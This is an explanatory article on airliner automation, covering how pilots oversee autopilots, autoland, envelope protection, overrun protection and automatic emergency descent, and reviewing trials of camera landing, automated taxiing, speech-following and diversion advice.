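# The growing scope of flight automation and the case for human oversight

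## How pilots and automation share the tasks of a flight

Flight automation is equipment that does part of a pilot's work in flying an aircraft. On a modern airliner it holds altitude and speed, follows a stored route and, at suitably equipped runways, lands the aircraft. Each of these functions follows rules that engineers fixed in advance to control a quantity that an instrument can measure. Developers are now working on a different kind of function, which would recognise a runway in a camera image, understand a controller's speech or choose an airport to divert to. Airlines keep pilots on board partly to oversee the automation, which means monitoring it with the knowledge, time and means to correct or stop it. People in aviation disagree about whether this arrangement should continue as automation takes on harder tasks.

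### From gate to gate

An airliner normally has two pilots at the controls, a captain and a first officer. On each flight, one is the pilot flying, who controls the flight path, and the other is the pilot monitoring, who checks and challenges the pilot flying and handles communications. Either the captain or the first officer may be the pilot flying, according to an airline pilot writing for The Points Guy, a travel site.

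The pilot monitoring used to be called the "pilot not flying". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, dropped that name in *AC 120-71A* (2003), saying it "misses the point" because accident data, studies of crews and pilots' own experience all pointed to the value of the second pilot as a monitor.

Pilots spend much of their time at the gate setting up the flight management system, the computer that stores the route and calculates the path and speeds along it. They enter and check the route, the weights and the performance figures. A mistake at this stage matters a good deal because the automation will later follow any wrong number they enter. It is also hard to type carefully at the gate. A presentation from the National Academies lists the gate agent, the cabin crew, maintenance, the fuellers and air traffic control among those who bring the crew information, often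 when it suits the sender rather than when the crew is ready.

The pilot flying taxis by hand while the pilot monitoring talks to the controllers. On the runway, the autothrottle, which moves the engine levers, usually sets the thrust, and the pilot flying lifts the aircraft off by hand. During the climb, the pilot flying engages the autopilot, which moves the control surfaces.

An autopilot can take its target from the flight management system, so that the aircraft follows the stored route, or from a pilot, who dials a heading or an altitude into a panel, typically because a controller has just asked for it. The Flight Safety Foundation (2000), a non-profit safety body, describes crews mixing the two, with the computer steering left and right while a pilot selects the climb or descent. In its account, the pilot flying always keeps the authority to choose the mixture. A pilot who knows only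 that the autopilot is on therefore knows little about what it is doing, so both pilots have to read the active modes from the flight mode annunciator, a strip on their displays. Confusion about modes appears often enough in accident and incident data that the FAA singles it out for special attention in training.

In cruise, hours may pass in which nobody touches the control column. Even then, according to the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), the pilot flying "is always controlling the airplane whether autoflight systems are on or off". This makes a particular person answerable for noticing when the path is wrong. The FAA worries that an airline whose rules cover only the use of the automation may end up placing responsibility for the path on the automation. In its 2017 guidance, the FAA assigned managing the flight path to the pilot flying and monitoring it to the pilot monitoring.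 In 2022 it assigned monitoring to both, which fits a flight deck where the pilot flying also spends most of the trip watching.

The descent and approach bring more radio calls, more mode changes and less time to correct mistakes. The two pilots check each other during this phase, and the FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017) gives an example. When the aircraft drifts above the glide path, the pilot monitoring calls "1-dot high", where a dot is a mark on the display. The pilot flying replies "correcting" and adjusts the flight path. If the pilot flying does not respond to two challenges in a row, and safety requires it, the pilot monitoring says "I have control, going around", takes over as pilot flying and abandons the approach.

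This oversight is unusually clear-cut, with a known limit, standard phrases and a right to take over. Overseeing the autopilot is less so. A pilot who doubts it can change its target, change its mode or disconnect it, but can learn what it is about to do only from the displays and from knowing how the system works. One of the pilots usually lands by hand and then taxis to the gate.

### Four functions in two tasks

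*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and a single system can automate each function to a different degree.

Two tasks from the cruise show how this works. One is holding an altitude. The other is steering around a thunderstorm.

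| Function | Holding an altitude | Steering around a storm |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Sensors measure air pressure, and a computer converts it to altitude | Radar detects rain ahead; pilots add what they see, and reports from other crews |
| Analysing it | The autopilot subtracts measured from selected altitude | Pilots judge whether the storm is growing, where it is moving and what may lie hidden behind the heaviest rain |
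| Deciding | A pilot selects the altitude; the autopilot works out the correction | Pilots choose a side and a distance, weigh fuel, and ask the controller |
| Acting | The autopilot moves the elevator | A pilot dials a heading, and the autopilot flies the turn |

The altitude column is arithmetic nearly all the way down. In simplified form, the autopilot commands

climb rate = k × (selected altitude − measured altitude)

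where k is a constant that the designers choose. With k at 5 per minute, an aircraft 100 feet low climbs at 500 feet per minute, and at 250 feet per minute once it is 50 feet low, so it settles onto the altitude without overshooting. Real control laws have more terms, but an engineer can write them all down and test them against every altitude the aircraft will reach.

Nobody can write down the storm column in that way. Automation already does much of the acquiring and nearly all of the acting, while the crew still performs the two functions in between. When developers speak of automating harder tasks, they are mostly proposing to automate these two functions.

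Parasuraman and colleagues judged an automation design mainly by its effect on the performance of the people who work with it, because automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it. They then considered its reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision, and did not treat more automation as better or worse in itself. The FAA takes a related view, based on airline practice. It advises operators against ranking their procedures by rigid "levels of automation", because crews switch the autopilot, the autothrottle and the flight management system on and off in combinations that do not fit a single scale.

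### Scope, complexity and authority

People arguing about "more automation" tend to conflate task scope, task complexity and authority. Task scope is the set of flight tasks that automation performs, whatever their difficulty. Task complexity is how far a task depends on interpreting scenes, speech or unforeseen situations, as opposed to controlling measured quantities by fixed rules. Authority is the ability of the pilot or the automation to make a decision without needing the other's approval. Any one of the three can increase while the other two stay the same.

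Adding an autothrottle to an aircraft with an autopilot expands the scope of automation from holding altitude to holding speed as well. Speed is no harder to measure than altitude, and the pilot still sets the target and can disconnect the system at any time.

In an automatic landing, the autopilot usually follows radio beams from transmitters beside the runway. If designers replaced the beams with a camera and software that finds the runway in the image, the task would be the same, and the pilots would still monitor it and could still break off the approach. But the automation would be much more complex, because the software would have to cope with glare, snow and taxiways that look like runways.

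Automation can also be given more authority without other changes. Envelope protection is flight-control software that resists or prevents manoeuvres beyond the aircraft's safe limits. In one design, the stick becomes harder to pull near the limit, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can still exceed it. In another, the software keeps the aircraft within the limit however hard the pilot pulls. The two designs can use the same sensors and the same limit, but the pilot has final authority in the first and the software has it in the second.

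The separation has some support in *Human-Centered Aviation Automation* (Billings, 1996), a NASA review of experience with highly automated aircraft, which named the complexity of automation, its autonomy and the coupling between its parts as distinct sources of trouble. The separation also limits what decades of safe growth in scope can show. That record is good evidence about automation that controls measured quantities, but much weaker evidence about software that has to interpret a scene, and it does not settle who should decide when the software and the pilot disagree. Regulators' scales can blur the separation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI into assistance to people, teaming with people and advanced automation, which describes the machine's part in the work more than the difficulty of the work.

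### What oversight can mean

"Human oversight" is just as elastic. An airliner makes use of at least four arrangements on a single flight.

A pilot may have to approve each action the automation takes. In many flight management systems, when a pilot edits the route, the display shows the new route as a proposal, and the aircraft keeps to the old one until the pilot confirms the change.

A pilot may instead monitor the automation and can intervene. For example, the autopilot levels off at the selected altitude without needing confirmation, and both pilots check that it does.

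For many systems, pilots rely on alerts. A message appears if the oil pressure leaves its limits, for example, so crews do not watch it continuously during a nine-hour flight.

Some functions get no human attention in flight. The computer that meters fuel to a jet engine adjusts the flow far too quickly for a pilot to approve or even follow. People check the system before the aircraft enters service, through certification, in which a regulator examines the design and the evidence for it.

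These arrangements make different demands. Approval takes a little time for every action, so it suits rare decisions but not rapid ones. Monitoring takes continuous attention, which people find hard to sustain when faults are rare. Alerting works only if some device can detect the fault. Detecting a problem with oil pressure is easy, but detecting that a camera system has identified the wrong strip of tarmac with high confidence is much harder. Certification relies on engineers foreseeing the conditions the system will meet.

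*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a general framework for AI systems rather than a study of cockpits, distinguishes handover from error detection. In handover, a person takes over because the system has failed or reached the limit of its competence. In error detection, which the framework ranks as more demanding, a person has to notice that a system still in operation is making a mistake. Alerts mostly prepare pilots for handover, while monitoring also requires them to detect errors. A disconnect button gives pilots the control to act, but the framework holds that a person can intervene in either case only with both that control and enough understanding to see that action is needed.

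Gaube and colleagues also describe oversight by people who are not present when a system is used. Designers can watch its behaviour over many uses and then retrain or redesign it, and compliance staff can enforce the rules that apply to it. Certification belongs with this slower kind of oversight, although in aviation much of the work is done before an aircraft carries passengers. Taking a pilot out of the loop therefore shifts the burden of oversight to people who act before or after the flight and cannot see the conditions during it, such as a storm.

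### The pilot in command

US law puts one person, the pilot in command, in charge of a flight. Under *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, a rule in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), this pilot is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the operation of the aircraft. The pilot may also depart from the rules as needed to deal with an emergency that requires immediate action. AOPA, an American pilots' association, compares this power to that of captains in the days of sail. For airlines, the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) also gives the pilot in command full control and authority "without limitation, over other crewmembers and their duties". On an airliner the pilot in command is ordinarily the captain, who remains in command when the first officer is the pilot flying.

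This wording establishes which person answers for the flight and who outranks whom in the crew. On a plain reading, it does not specify what a flight-control computer must do when the captain pulls on the stick, since a computer is not a crewmember. If the pilot cannot override an aircraft's envelope protection, the captain is still the final authority in law but cannot make the aircraft perform certain manoeuvres. A more capable machine could widen this gap between legal and technical authority without any change to the regulations. Gaube and colleagues warn of a form of this gap in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the agency to prevent it.

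As automation takes on more complex flight tasks, does human oversight become more necessary, less effective or both, and who should have authority over those tasks? One position is that the pilot should keep final authority over every task, because the hardest situations are the ones designers did not foresee. Another is that authority should pass to the automation in steps, each taken only once there is evidence that the automation can do the task safely. The most far-reaching position is that the automation should have the final say on some tasks, because a pilot's intervention would come too late or do more harm than good.

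## What automation does in service today

Six functions on certified airliners illustrate the growth of flight automation: autopilot, flight management, automatic landing, envelope protection, runway-overrun protection and automatic emergency descent. Over about ninety years, automation has progressed from holding a heading to starting an emergency descent without a command from anyone on board. These functions rely almost entirely on measurements, and very little of what they do resembles a pilot looking out of the window.

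### The autopilot and flight management

Airliners had autopilots by the 1930s. Pilots had to enter each command directly into early versions, according to *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General. Flight management systems, which spread with the airliners of the early 1980s, let pilots program or upload a whole route. Automation can now control an aircraft from just after take-off until it lands.

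A flight management system calculates the aircraft's position from its navigation sensors, compares it with the stored route and sends targets to the autopilot and autothrottle. It uses geometry to produce some results that look like judgement. To descend from 35,000 feet along a 3-degree slope, for example, an aircraft needs a horizontal distance of 35,000 ÷ tan 3°, or about 668,000 feet (110 nautical miles). The pilots still choose the airport, but the computer can correct this distance for wind and speed limits and mark where the descent should begin.

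Pilots can override either system, and the FAA requires a quick way to disengage the autopilot. It also forbids airlines to use the autopilot below 500 feet after take-off unless the agency has approved a lower height. In practice, crews have limited freedom to leave the automation off. Above 29,000 feet, the minimum vertical spacing between aircraft has fallen from 2,000 feet to 1,000, and airlines require crews to use the autopilot to maintain it. By 2016 the FAA had also introduced more than 1,550 flight procedures that use automated navigation.

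### Automatic landing

Automatic landing is older than flight management. *Automatic Landings in Daily Operation*, an article by Captain Christian Norden in Airbus's safety magazine, dates the first fully automatic landing with passengers to 9 January 1969, when a Caravelle on a French domestic flight landed at Paris-Orly. Airbus's slides on low-visibility operations (2019) put it in 1968.

The aircraft finds the runway by radio, using the instrument landing system (ILS). A transmitter called the localiser sends out two overlapping beams with different tones, one stronger to the left of the runway's centreline and the other stronger to the right. A receiver on the aircraft compares the strength of the two tones, which is equal when the aircraft is on the centreline. A second transmitter, the glide slope, does the same for the vertical path. The autopilot steers until the difference in each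 pair of tones is zero, using the same kind of arithmetic as it does to hold an altitude.

A landing goes roughly as follows:

1. Before the approach, the crew checks that the airline has approved the runway for automatic landing, that the wind is within limits and that no failure has reduced the aircraft's landing capability. The FAA's *ENR 5.7*, a guide to flight hazards, also tells pilots to look for notices about faulty ground equipment, such as a localiser that is unusable beyond the start of the runway, and to tell the controller what they intend.
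2. The autopilot captures the localiser and the glide slope and follows both down, while the pilots confirm the modes on their displays.
3. At the decision height, the crew must see enough of the runway or its lights to continue, or else abandon the approach.
4. Close to the ground, the autopilot uses a radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing a signal off the surface below. It raises the nose to soften the touchdown, lines the aircraft up with the runway and reduces thrust. In one landing that Norden describes, the last two of these began at 30 feet.
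5. After touchdown, the autopilot follows the localiser along the runway. Norden regards the landing as unfinished until the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed.

The decision height depends partly on what happens if the equipment fails. Airbus gives 200 feet for the least demanding category of approach, 100 feet for the next and 50 feet for an automatic landing in which the crew is the only backup. If a redundant system can complete the landing after a failure, there is no decision height, and the crew may land with as little as 75 metres of visibility along the runway. At a typical landing speed of 70 metres per second, an airliner covers that distance in about a second. The pilots can still disconnect the autopilot, but they would have almost no outside view to steer by.

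The automation also depends on people keeping the radio signals free of interference. In poor visibility, controllers keep aircraft and vehicles away from the antennas. In good weather they may not, and Norden warns crews that the beams may then fluctuate. An Airbus crew practised an automatic landing in clear weather at New York's JFK airport. The crosswind was just under the limit, and the aircraft was too fast at 500 feet. Another jet had just taken off from the same runway, and the localiser signal drifted. The aircraft veered left after touchdown and hit two runway edge lights before it came back under control, but the only damage to it was scraped paint. The crew had applied full right rudder and disconnected the autopilot three seconds after touchdown. Norden advises crews to take over as soon as something goes wrong and never to "assist" the autopilot with the pedals.

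In Singapore, a similar disturbance set off a red warning at about 200 feet, and the crew, who could already see the runway, landed by hand. In Taipei, the aircraft touched down normally but then wandered left and then right until the crew disconnected the autopilot. Norden mentions no warning in that case. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, the Singapore landing was a handover, while the Taipei crew had to detect the error themselves.

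Unsuccessful automatic landings are uncommon. One European airline recorded 725 automatic landings over three years and counted five as unsuccessful, none with significant consequences. The 99.3 per cent success rate is good for a tool in daily use, but the record is weak evidence about rare disasters. Even 725 independent landings without harm would rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only harm rates above about one in 240 (3 ÷ 725).

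### Envelope protection and the last word

The pilot can overrule the automation in all these functions. On some aircraft, however, the pilot cannot overrule envelope protection, because it applies to the pilot's own commands. Envelope protection became practical with fly-by-wire, in which computers read the movements of the pilot's controls and send electrical signals to the control surfaces. Airbus introduced both on the A320 in 1988.

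Airbus software keeps speed, pitch, bank, structural load and angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) within limits (Airbus, 2023). It can also add thrust when the aircraft is running short of energy. If a pilot pulls the stick fully back, the aircraft pitches up only as far as the limits allow. In *Safety in Avionics*, Evans (1999) calls these "hard" constraints and reports Airbus's reasoning that they let pilots get the most out of the aircraft more consistently, with less risk of overstressing it.

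Boeing took a different approach on the 777, its first fully fly-by-wire airliner, which entered service in 1995. *Boeing B-777*, a chapter by a Boeing engineer (Bartley, 2001), distinguishes envelope limiting, which prevents a pilot from going past a limit, from envelope protection, which only deters the pilot from doing so. When a 777 pilot tries to bank too steeply, a motor pushes back on the control wheel, and a pilot who pushes harder can still bank further. Near a stall, the pilot has to pull much harder on the column to keep slowing down. Boeing (2000) says it believes that "pilots, not computers, should have final authority over an airplane".

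The Airbus design suits a startled pilot close to the ground, who needs all the performance the wing can give and has no time to find the limit by feel. Boeing's suits an emergency in which exceeding the limit is less harmful than staying within it, but it also lets a pilot exceed the limit by mistake. Accident figures do not show which advantage matters more. Airbus reports 89 per cent fewer loss-of-control accidents on the latest generation of airliners with envelope protection, but it includes Boeing's 777 and 787 in that group. Those airliners also differ from older ones in many other ways. SKYbrary's *SE040*, an entry in an online aviation safety library, records a recommendation that manufacturers protect new designs "using hard or soft limits", which accepts either approach.

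The two designs also differ less in practice than the slogans suggest. Airbus's protections keep working after any single failure but may be lost after several, and crews can fly beyond the limits by selecting a different control mode. The 777 switches to a mode without envelope protection after enough failures, for example if it loses all airspeed and altitude data. Pilots of either aircraft can therefore regain full authority when their instruments are least reliable.

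### Runway-overrun protection

Airbus introduced its runway-overrun system on the A380 in 2009. The software predicts where a landing aircraft will stop. If deceleration were constant, the distance would be

stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

An aircraft that touches down at 70 metres per second and slows by 2 metres per second every second needs 1,225 metres to stop. A tailwind that adds 10 per cent to its speed over the ground adds 21 per cent, or 257 metres, to that distance. Airbus' *Introduction to ROPS* (2015) describes an A380 landing in which a strengthening tailwind lengthened the stopping distance, and ROPS alerted the crew when the aircraft was 10 feet above the runway.

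The real calculation also uses weight, wind and the aircraft's path towards the runway (Jacob, Lignée and Villaumé, 2009, *The Runway Overrun Prevention System*). Below 500 feet, the system calculates one distance for a dry runway and another for a wet one. If even the dry distance is too long, it warns the crew that the runway is too short, adding a repeated voice call below 200 feet. If only the wet distance is too long, the message begins "IF WET". The pilots establish whether the runway is wet and, in both cases, decide whether to abandon the landing.

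On the ground the system can act as well as warn. It continually updates its predicted stopping point from the aircraft's measured deceleration, so the prediction accounts for a slippery surface. If that point lies beyond the end of the runway and the crew is using automatic braking, the system applies the brakes fully. It also calls for full reverse thrust, which the crew has to select. Pilots can normally override automatic brakes by pressing the pedals.

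Airbus' *ROPS et Al* (2014) reports that the system had prevented three overruns by June 2014. This is the manufacturer's own count, and it depends on a judgement about what the crews would have done without the alerts. By 2016, Airbus offered the system on every aircraft type it was building (Airbus, 2016).

### Automatic emergency descent

On 14 August 2005 an airliner lost cabin pressure while climbing out of Larnaca in Cyprus. The crew did not notice, and both pilots passed out from lack of oxygen. The autopilot had no instruction to descend when the cabin lost pressure, so it kept flying, with 121 people on board, until the aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed near Athens. Airbus' *Safety Innovation #9* (2023) cites the accident as a reason for automatic emergency descent.

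The Airbus A350-1000, first delivered in February 2018, can descend automatically if the cabin loses pressure. According to Airbus (2018), the system alerts the crew when cabin pressure falls below a set limit. If nobody reacts within 15 seconds, it engages the autopilot and takes the aircraft down to a safer altitude, avoiding high terrain. Pilots can also start the descent themselves with a button and the speed brakes. At high altitude, a person without a mask may have 15 seconds or less of useful consciousness, so a lack of response in that time is fair evidence that nobody is able to respond. A pilot who is awake can respond before the 15 seconds are up or disconnect the autopilot afterwards.

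Pilots who are awake may also hesitate. ATSB (2023), a report by Australia's transport safety investigator, describes a crew who received an alert that the cabin altitude was too high. The procedure was to put on oxygen masks and descend, but the pressurisation readings looked normal, so the crew doubted the alert and consulted a manual. They put on their masks about seven minutes later and began a diversion to Adelaide. A fixed rule avoids that delay but gives no weight to the readings that made the crew doubtful. For loss of pressure, this is usually worthwhile because an unnecessary descent is much less dangerous than an unconscious crew.

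### The six functions side by side

The table gives the six functions in order of first airline service and divides each into the four functions of Parasuraman and colleagues.

| System | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Deciding | Acting | Pilot override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot (by the 1930s) | Heading, altitude | Gap between target and measurement | Size of the correction; pilots set the target | Moves the control surfaces | Change the target or disconnect |
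| Automatic landing (1968 or 1969) | ILS signals, height above ground | Distance from the beams | When to raise the nose, align and cut thrust | Lands and steers along the runway | Disconnect, then land by hand or go around |
| Flight management (early 1980s) | Position, speed, stored route | Path and timing | Next target along the route that pilots entered | Sends targets to the autopilot and autothrottle | Change the route or mode, or disconnect |
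| Envelope protection (1988) | Angle of attack, speed, bank, load | Closeness to a limit | Whether to resist or block a command | Adds force to the controls or restricts the manoeuvre | Boeing 777: push or pull harder. Airbus: not in the normal mode |
| Runway-overrun protection (2009) | Ground speed, position, wind, deceleration | Predicted stopping point | Whether to warn or brake fully | Gives alerts; brakes on the ground | Crew decides on go-around and reverse thrust, and can take over braking |
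| Automatic emergency descent (2018) | Cabin pressure, crew response | Comparison with a limit and a countdown | Whether to descend | Flies the descent | Respond in time or disconnect |

Automation now handles landing, braking and emergency response as well as the flight path, but its authority has grown in fewer areas. Airbus's hard limits can block a command from a pilot who is fit to fly, while automatic emergency descent starts only if the pilots do not act.

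### Crew numbers and flight hours

The size of the cockpit crew is a rough measure of how much automation does. Airliners once carried five people in the cockpit: two pilots, a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer. According to Joe Houghton of Airbus's Miami training centre, the radio operator and navigator disappeared in the 1960s and the flight engineer two decades later (Werfelman, 2018).

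Automation was only one influence on crew size. US rules used to require a radio operator when a flight communicated by radiotelegraph. Voice radio let pilots talk to controllers themselves, so the task passed to them rather than to a machine. Labour relations also mattered. Boeing required three crew members on the first 737s partly because of the policy of the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a pilots' union. The union's statement *Aviation's Safeguard* recounts the episode. ALPA campaigns against smaller crews, but here it is describing its own influence.

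The index has also stayed at a crew of two while Airbus added automation that intervenes more, including hard limits, automatic braking to prevent runway overruns, and automatic emergency descent.

Aviation became safer as crews shrank. In a NASA presentation, O'Connor puts the accident rate at 15 times today's when crews had five members and 10 times today's when they had three. But aircraft, engines, navigation aids and training all improved over the same decades, so these figures don't show that smaller crews made flying safer.

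Another popular measure is the share of flight time in which pilots use automation, which the FAA estimates at 90 per cent, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General. This figure doesn't measure how much of the pilots' work the automation does, since the autopilot may fly an entire detour that the pilots planned.

Nobody appears to have published a matching figure for the share of tasks, and the answer would depend on how finely one divided the work. *High-fidelity Task Analysis Identifying the Needs of Future Cockpits* (Ebrecht, 2023) builds an inventory from the individual actions in the standard procedures for an Airbus A320. *Quantifying automatable checklist items on a commercial flightdeck* (Reitsma, van Paassen and colleagues, 2021) counts the checklist items that a machine could perform. That count measures what designers could automate rather than what they have already automated,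 and it gives flipping a switch the same weight as a harder step.

### Measured quantities and interpreted scenes

All six functions act on quantities that instruments can measure. None of them recognises an object in a camera image or works out what a controller means. A human pilot who lands has to find the runway by sight and judge the height above it, but automatic landing uses beams from transmitters on the ground instead. If a vehicle strayed onto the runway, the beams could still guide the aircraft towards it.

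The equipment has become much more complicated. The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995) reports that the final version of the 777's main flight-control software arrived 11 months late. The aircraft's three flight computers each contain three parallel channels that check one another. Much of the effort goes into handling faulty measurements. Bartley explains that the 777 takes the middle value from three radio altimeters. If they read 200, 205 and 500 feet, the computers use 205, and the bad reading does no harm. Airbus (2023) describes a more recent A350 autopilot that stays in control after some sensor and system failures. Airbus has been adding this capability to the A320 and A330 since 2020.

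This complexity is in the machinery, and it can make an aircraft harder to test and its behaviour harder for a pilot to predict. Task complexity has risen much less. The clearest increase is in runway-overrun protection, which predicts an outcome, whereas the early autopilot only corrected an error. Even so, engineers can write that prediction as a formula. These six functions do not cover every system, and one certified in 2025 or 2026 could be an exception. Emergency systems that land a small aircraft without a pilot already extend both scope and authority. In the airliner functions described here, however, people still interpret the situation. They keep the runway clear, judge whether it is wet and decide whether to continue an approach.

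## Systems on trial and forecasts of what will be automated next

Developers are testing automation for some of the tasks that people still do on airliners in service, and a few are flying aircraft with no pilot aboard. In most of these trials, a pilot sat at the controls ready to take over. The trials are therefore fair evidence that the automation can do a task in the chosen test conditions, but poor evidence of how often it would fail without a pilot. Much of the public information about them comes from the companies that ran them.

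### Seeing the runway and the taxiways

In June 2018 Airbus launched ATTOL (Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing), a project to test whether cameras could replace the radio beams that guide automatic landings.

A camera can guide an aircraft once software has found the runway in the image. Much of the rest is geometry. In simplified form,

distance = runway width ÷ apparent width

where the apparent width is the angle, in radians, that the runway takes up in the camera's view. A runway 45 metres wide that takes up 0.015 radians, a little under one degree, is 3,000 metres away. The slant of its edges shows whether the aircraft is left or right of the centreline, and the autopilot can then steer much as it does with radio beams.

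Finding the runway is the hard part. If the software mistook a taxiway half as wide for the runway, the formula would double the estimated distance, and the calculation would not reveal the mistake. Engineers cannot easily write rules that prevent such mistakes, so they train the software on examples, which takes a great deal of video. Airbus used about 450 of ATTOL's more than 500 test flights to collect that video (Airbus, 2020). Only six flights tested the automation itself, with five take-offs and landings on each.

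The first automatic take-offs took place at Toulouse on 18 December 2019, with two pilots and three engineers aboard. According to Airbus (2020), the pilots lined the aircraft up, engaged the autopilot, moved the throttle levers and then monitored the take-off. The aircraft held the centreline by camera and raised its nose at a speed the crew had entered beforehand. It made eight take-offs in four and a half hours.

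Airbus announced the project as a success and a world first, but gave no figures for errors or for how often the pilots stepped in. Even if all 30 landings went perfectly, they would rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about one in ten (3 ÷ 30). ATTOL could show that landing by camera was possible, but not that it was reliable, and Airbus ran it as a demonstrator, not to certify a product. Arne Stoschek, who led Wayfinder, the Airbus project that developed the vision software, told Airbus (2020) that the key challenge was how such a system reacts to unforeseen events. More video helps with that only if it includes similar events.

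DragonFly, the next Airbus demonstrator, began flying on an A350-1000 in July 2022 with three cameras mounted below the windscreen. Its taxi function did less than ATTOL's. According to *Airbus Tests Autonomous Flight Diversions, Taxiway Support* (2023), from the aviation news service AIN, it showed the crew the route that controllers had cleared and the permitted speed, and sounded an alert for obstacles or a runway in use. Airbus tested it in live conditions at Toulouse-Blagnac airport. The computer vision for landing and taxiing still needed work, and Airbus planned to build a database of runway approaches for it.

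Optimate, a three-year project that Airbus began in May 2024, returned to automatic taxiing. Most of its early testing used an electric truck that carried a full A350 cockpit, cameras, radar, GPS and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The truck had its own call sign and shared the Toulouse airfield with real traffic. In 2025 FlightGlobal reported more than 150 hours of tests, in which the truck left a simulated gate and taxied across the airfield while in contact with the tower. The collision-avoidance software treated the truck as if it had the A350's wingspan of 64.7 metres.

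Jonathan Rigaud, who leads Optimate, told FlightGlobal that the truck tests also showed GPS was not robust enough to establish an aircraft's position on the ground. An error of a few metres, which hardly matters in cruise, can cause a collision when one wingtip has to pass another. The team is considering quantum-based sensors instead. The finding is useful partly because it counts against the developer's own plans.

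Airbus then moved the equipment to an A350 and planned a gate-to-gate flight for early 2026, with a simulated weather diversion. *Airbus UpNext Completes Optimate Automated Ground Operations Campaign* (Comoglio, 2026) reported in October that the project had ended with 500 hours of testing on the tarmac. A regulator would also want to know how often a person had to intervene during those hours.

### Understanding radio instructions

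To follow a controller's instruction to turn left onto a heading of 210 degrees, software has to convert the sound into words, establish that the instruction is for its own aircraft, extract the direction and the heading, and read them back so that the controller can catch a mistake. It then passes the heading to the autopilot, and automation has handled the rest of the task for decades.

Merlin Labs, a Boston company, is developing a system that does all of this on a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine aircraft used for cargo and short passenger flights. CNN's aviation correspondent, Muntean, flew in one in Rhode Island and described the flight in *AI is learning to fly airplanes* in May 2026. By Muntean's account, the test pilot kept his hands off the controls while the software responded to spoken instructions in a synthetic voice. When an instruction called for a new course, the aircraft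 turned only after the pilot said "Authorize". It later flew the approach in a slight crosswind and stayed under automatic control until touchdown.

Muntean is a pilot and saw this first-hand, which makes his account better evidence than a press release, but it covers only one demonstration. The controller was a mock one, so the software did not have to cope with a busy frequency on which strangers talk over one another. DragonFly had similar help. It sent messages to controllers in a synthetic voice, but AIN reports that Airbus arranged those flights with specially trained French controllers.

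The word "Authorize" also indicates that the pilot held authority over the turn. The software interpreted the controller's instruction and proposed the turn, but the pilot could refuse it. To decide well, the pilot had to have heard the instruction too, because the proposed heading alone did not show whether the software had recognized the instruction correctly.

Merlin's larger flight counts are self-reported. The company told Muntean that it had completed hundreds of test flights. In 2023 it announced 25 autonomous flights from Fairbanks to places across Alaska, including Prudhoe Bay, with more than 60 hours under automatic control. AirlineGeeks' *Merlin Completes Autonomous Cessna Caravan Flights* (2023) reports that a safety pilot was aboard and that the FAA paid for the campaign through a $1 million contract. The FAA's funding of a demonstration does not mean that it found the system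 safe.

The company is seeking a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an aircraft design that a regulator has already certified, as FLYING magazine explains. Its progress in New Zealand gives an idea of the pace:

- In 2021 the New Zealand regulator and the FAA jointly approved the certification basis, the list of rules that the system must meet.
- In May 2025 New Zealand issued an experimental airworthiness certificate, which allowed certification flight tests to begin, as AIN's *Autonomous Merlin Pilot Wins Airworthiness Approval in New Zealand* (2025) reported.
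- In August 2026 Merlin announced that the regulator had accepted its test evidence for two components, the flight control computer and the automated communication system. AIN's *Merlin Clears a Certification Hurdle for AI in the Cockpit* (2026) puts this one stage short of final compliance.

Van der Merwe (2026), in *Merlin Labs Wins New Zealand Approval for AI Flight System Certification Path*, describes the August decision more cautiously, saying the regulator accepted only a plan for certification. The two reports differ on how far the regulator has gone, but in both, it has not certified the system.

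Merlin says that "certification and trust", rather than technology, are holding it back, according to Runway Girl Network's *Merlin Labs sees incremental path to pilot-free passenger flights* (2026). That is hard to accept as it stands, because regulators use certification to determine whether the technology is good enough. Mykel Kochenderfer, who studies autonomous aircraft at Stanford University, told Muntean that newer AI-assisted systems were a promising way to improve safety, but that the industry had "a long way to go" in hardening them.

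The novelty of such aircraft is also easy to overstate. In late 2024, AIN (2024) reported that the experimental Caravans of Merlin, Reliable Robotics and Xwing relied on improved versions of existing autopilots and on remote piloting, and that AI was not yet flying any aircraft. The complexity in Merlin's demonstration was mainly in processing spoken instructions.

### Advising on decisions

Choosing where to divert means weighing the weather, terrain, fuel, runways, and the condition of the aircraft and the people aboard. Three projects have tried to automate parts of that choice, giving their systems different degrees of authority.

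DragonFly went furthest. In one test over south-western France, an A350 bound for Lyon responded to a simulated medical emergency by diverting to Toulouse. The system selected the airport and planned a new route, allowing for terrain, weather and restricted airspace. Airbus (2023) says the system also communicated with air traffic control and the airline's operations centre. It could carry out the diversion by itself or advise the crew. Airbus did not publish how many diversions it tested or compare the system's choices with those pilots would have made.

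DragonFly also left a hard problem, detecting that a pilot is incapacitated, to another project. The A350's automatic emergency descent can rely on a pressure reading and a 15-second countdown. A pilot who falls ill in a normally pressurised cockpit gives no such clear signal, and a system that mistakenly took over from a healthy pilot would create an emergency. Airbus told AIN that it was working on detection but would not share details.

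Optimate handles a less desperate case. If the weather worsens at the destination, it alerts the crew and air traffic control and identifies the best alternative airport. FlightGlobal reports that the crew makes the final decision, which makes sense when there are healthy pilots on board and usually some time to think. Isabelle Lacaze, who led DragonFly, told AIN that Airbus was developing the technology for crews of two, and played down suggestions that it was preparing the way for single-pilot airliners.

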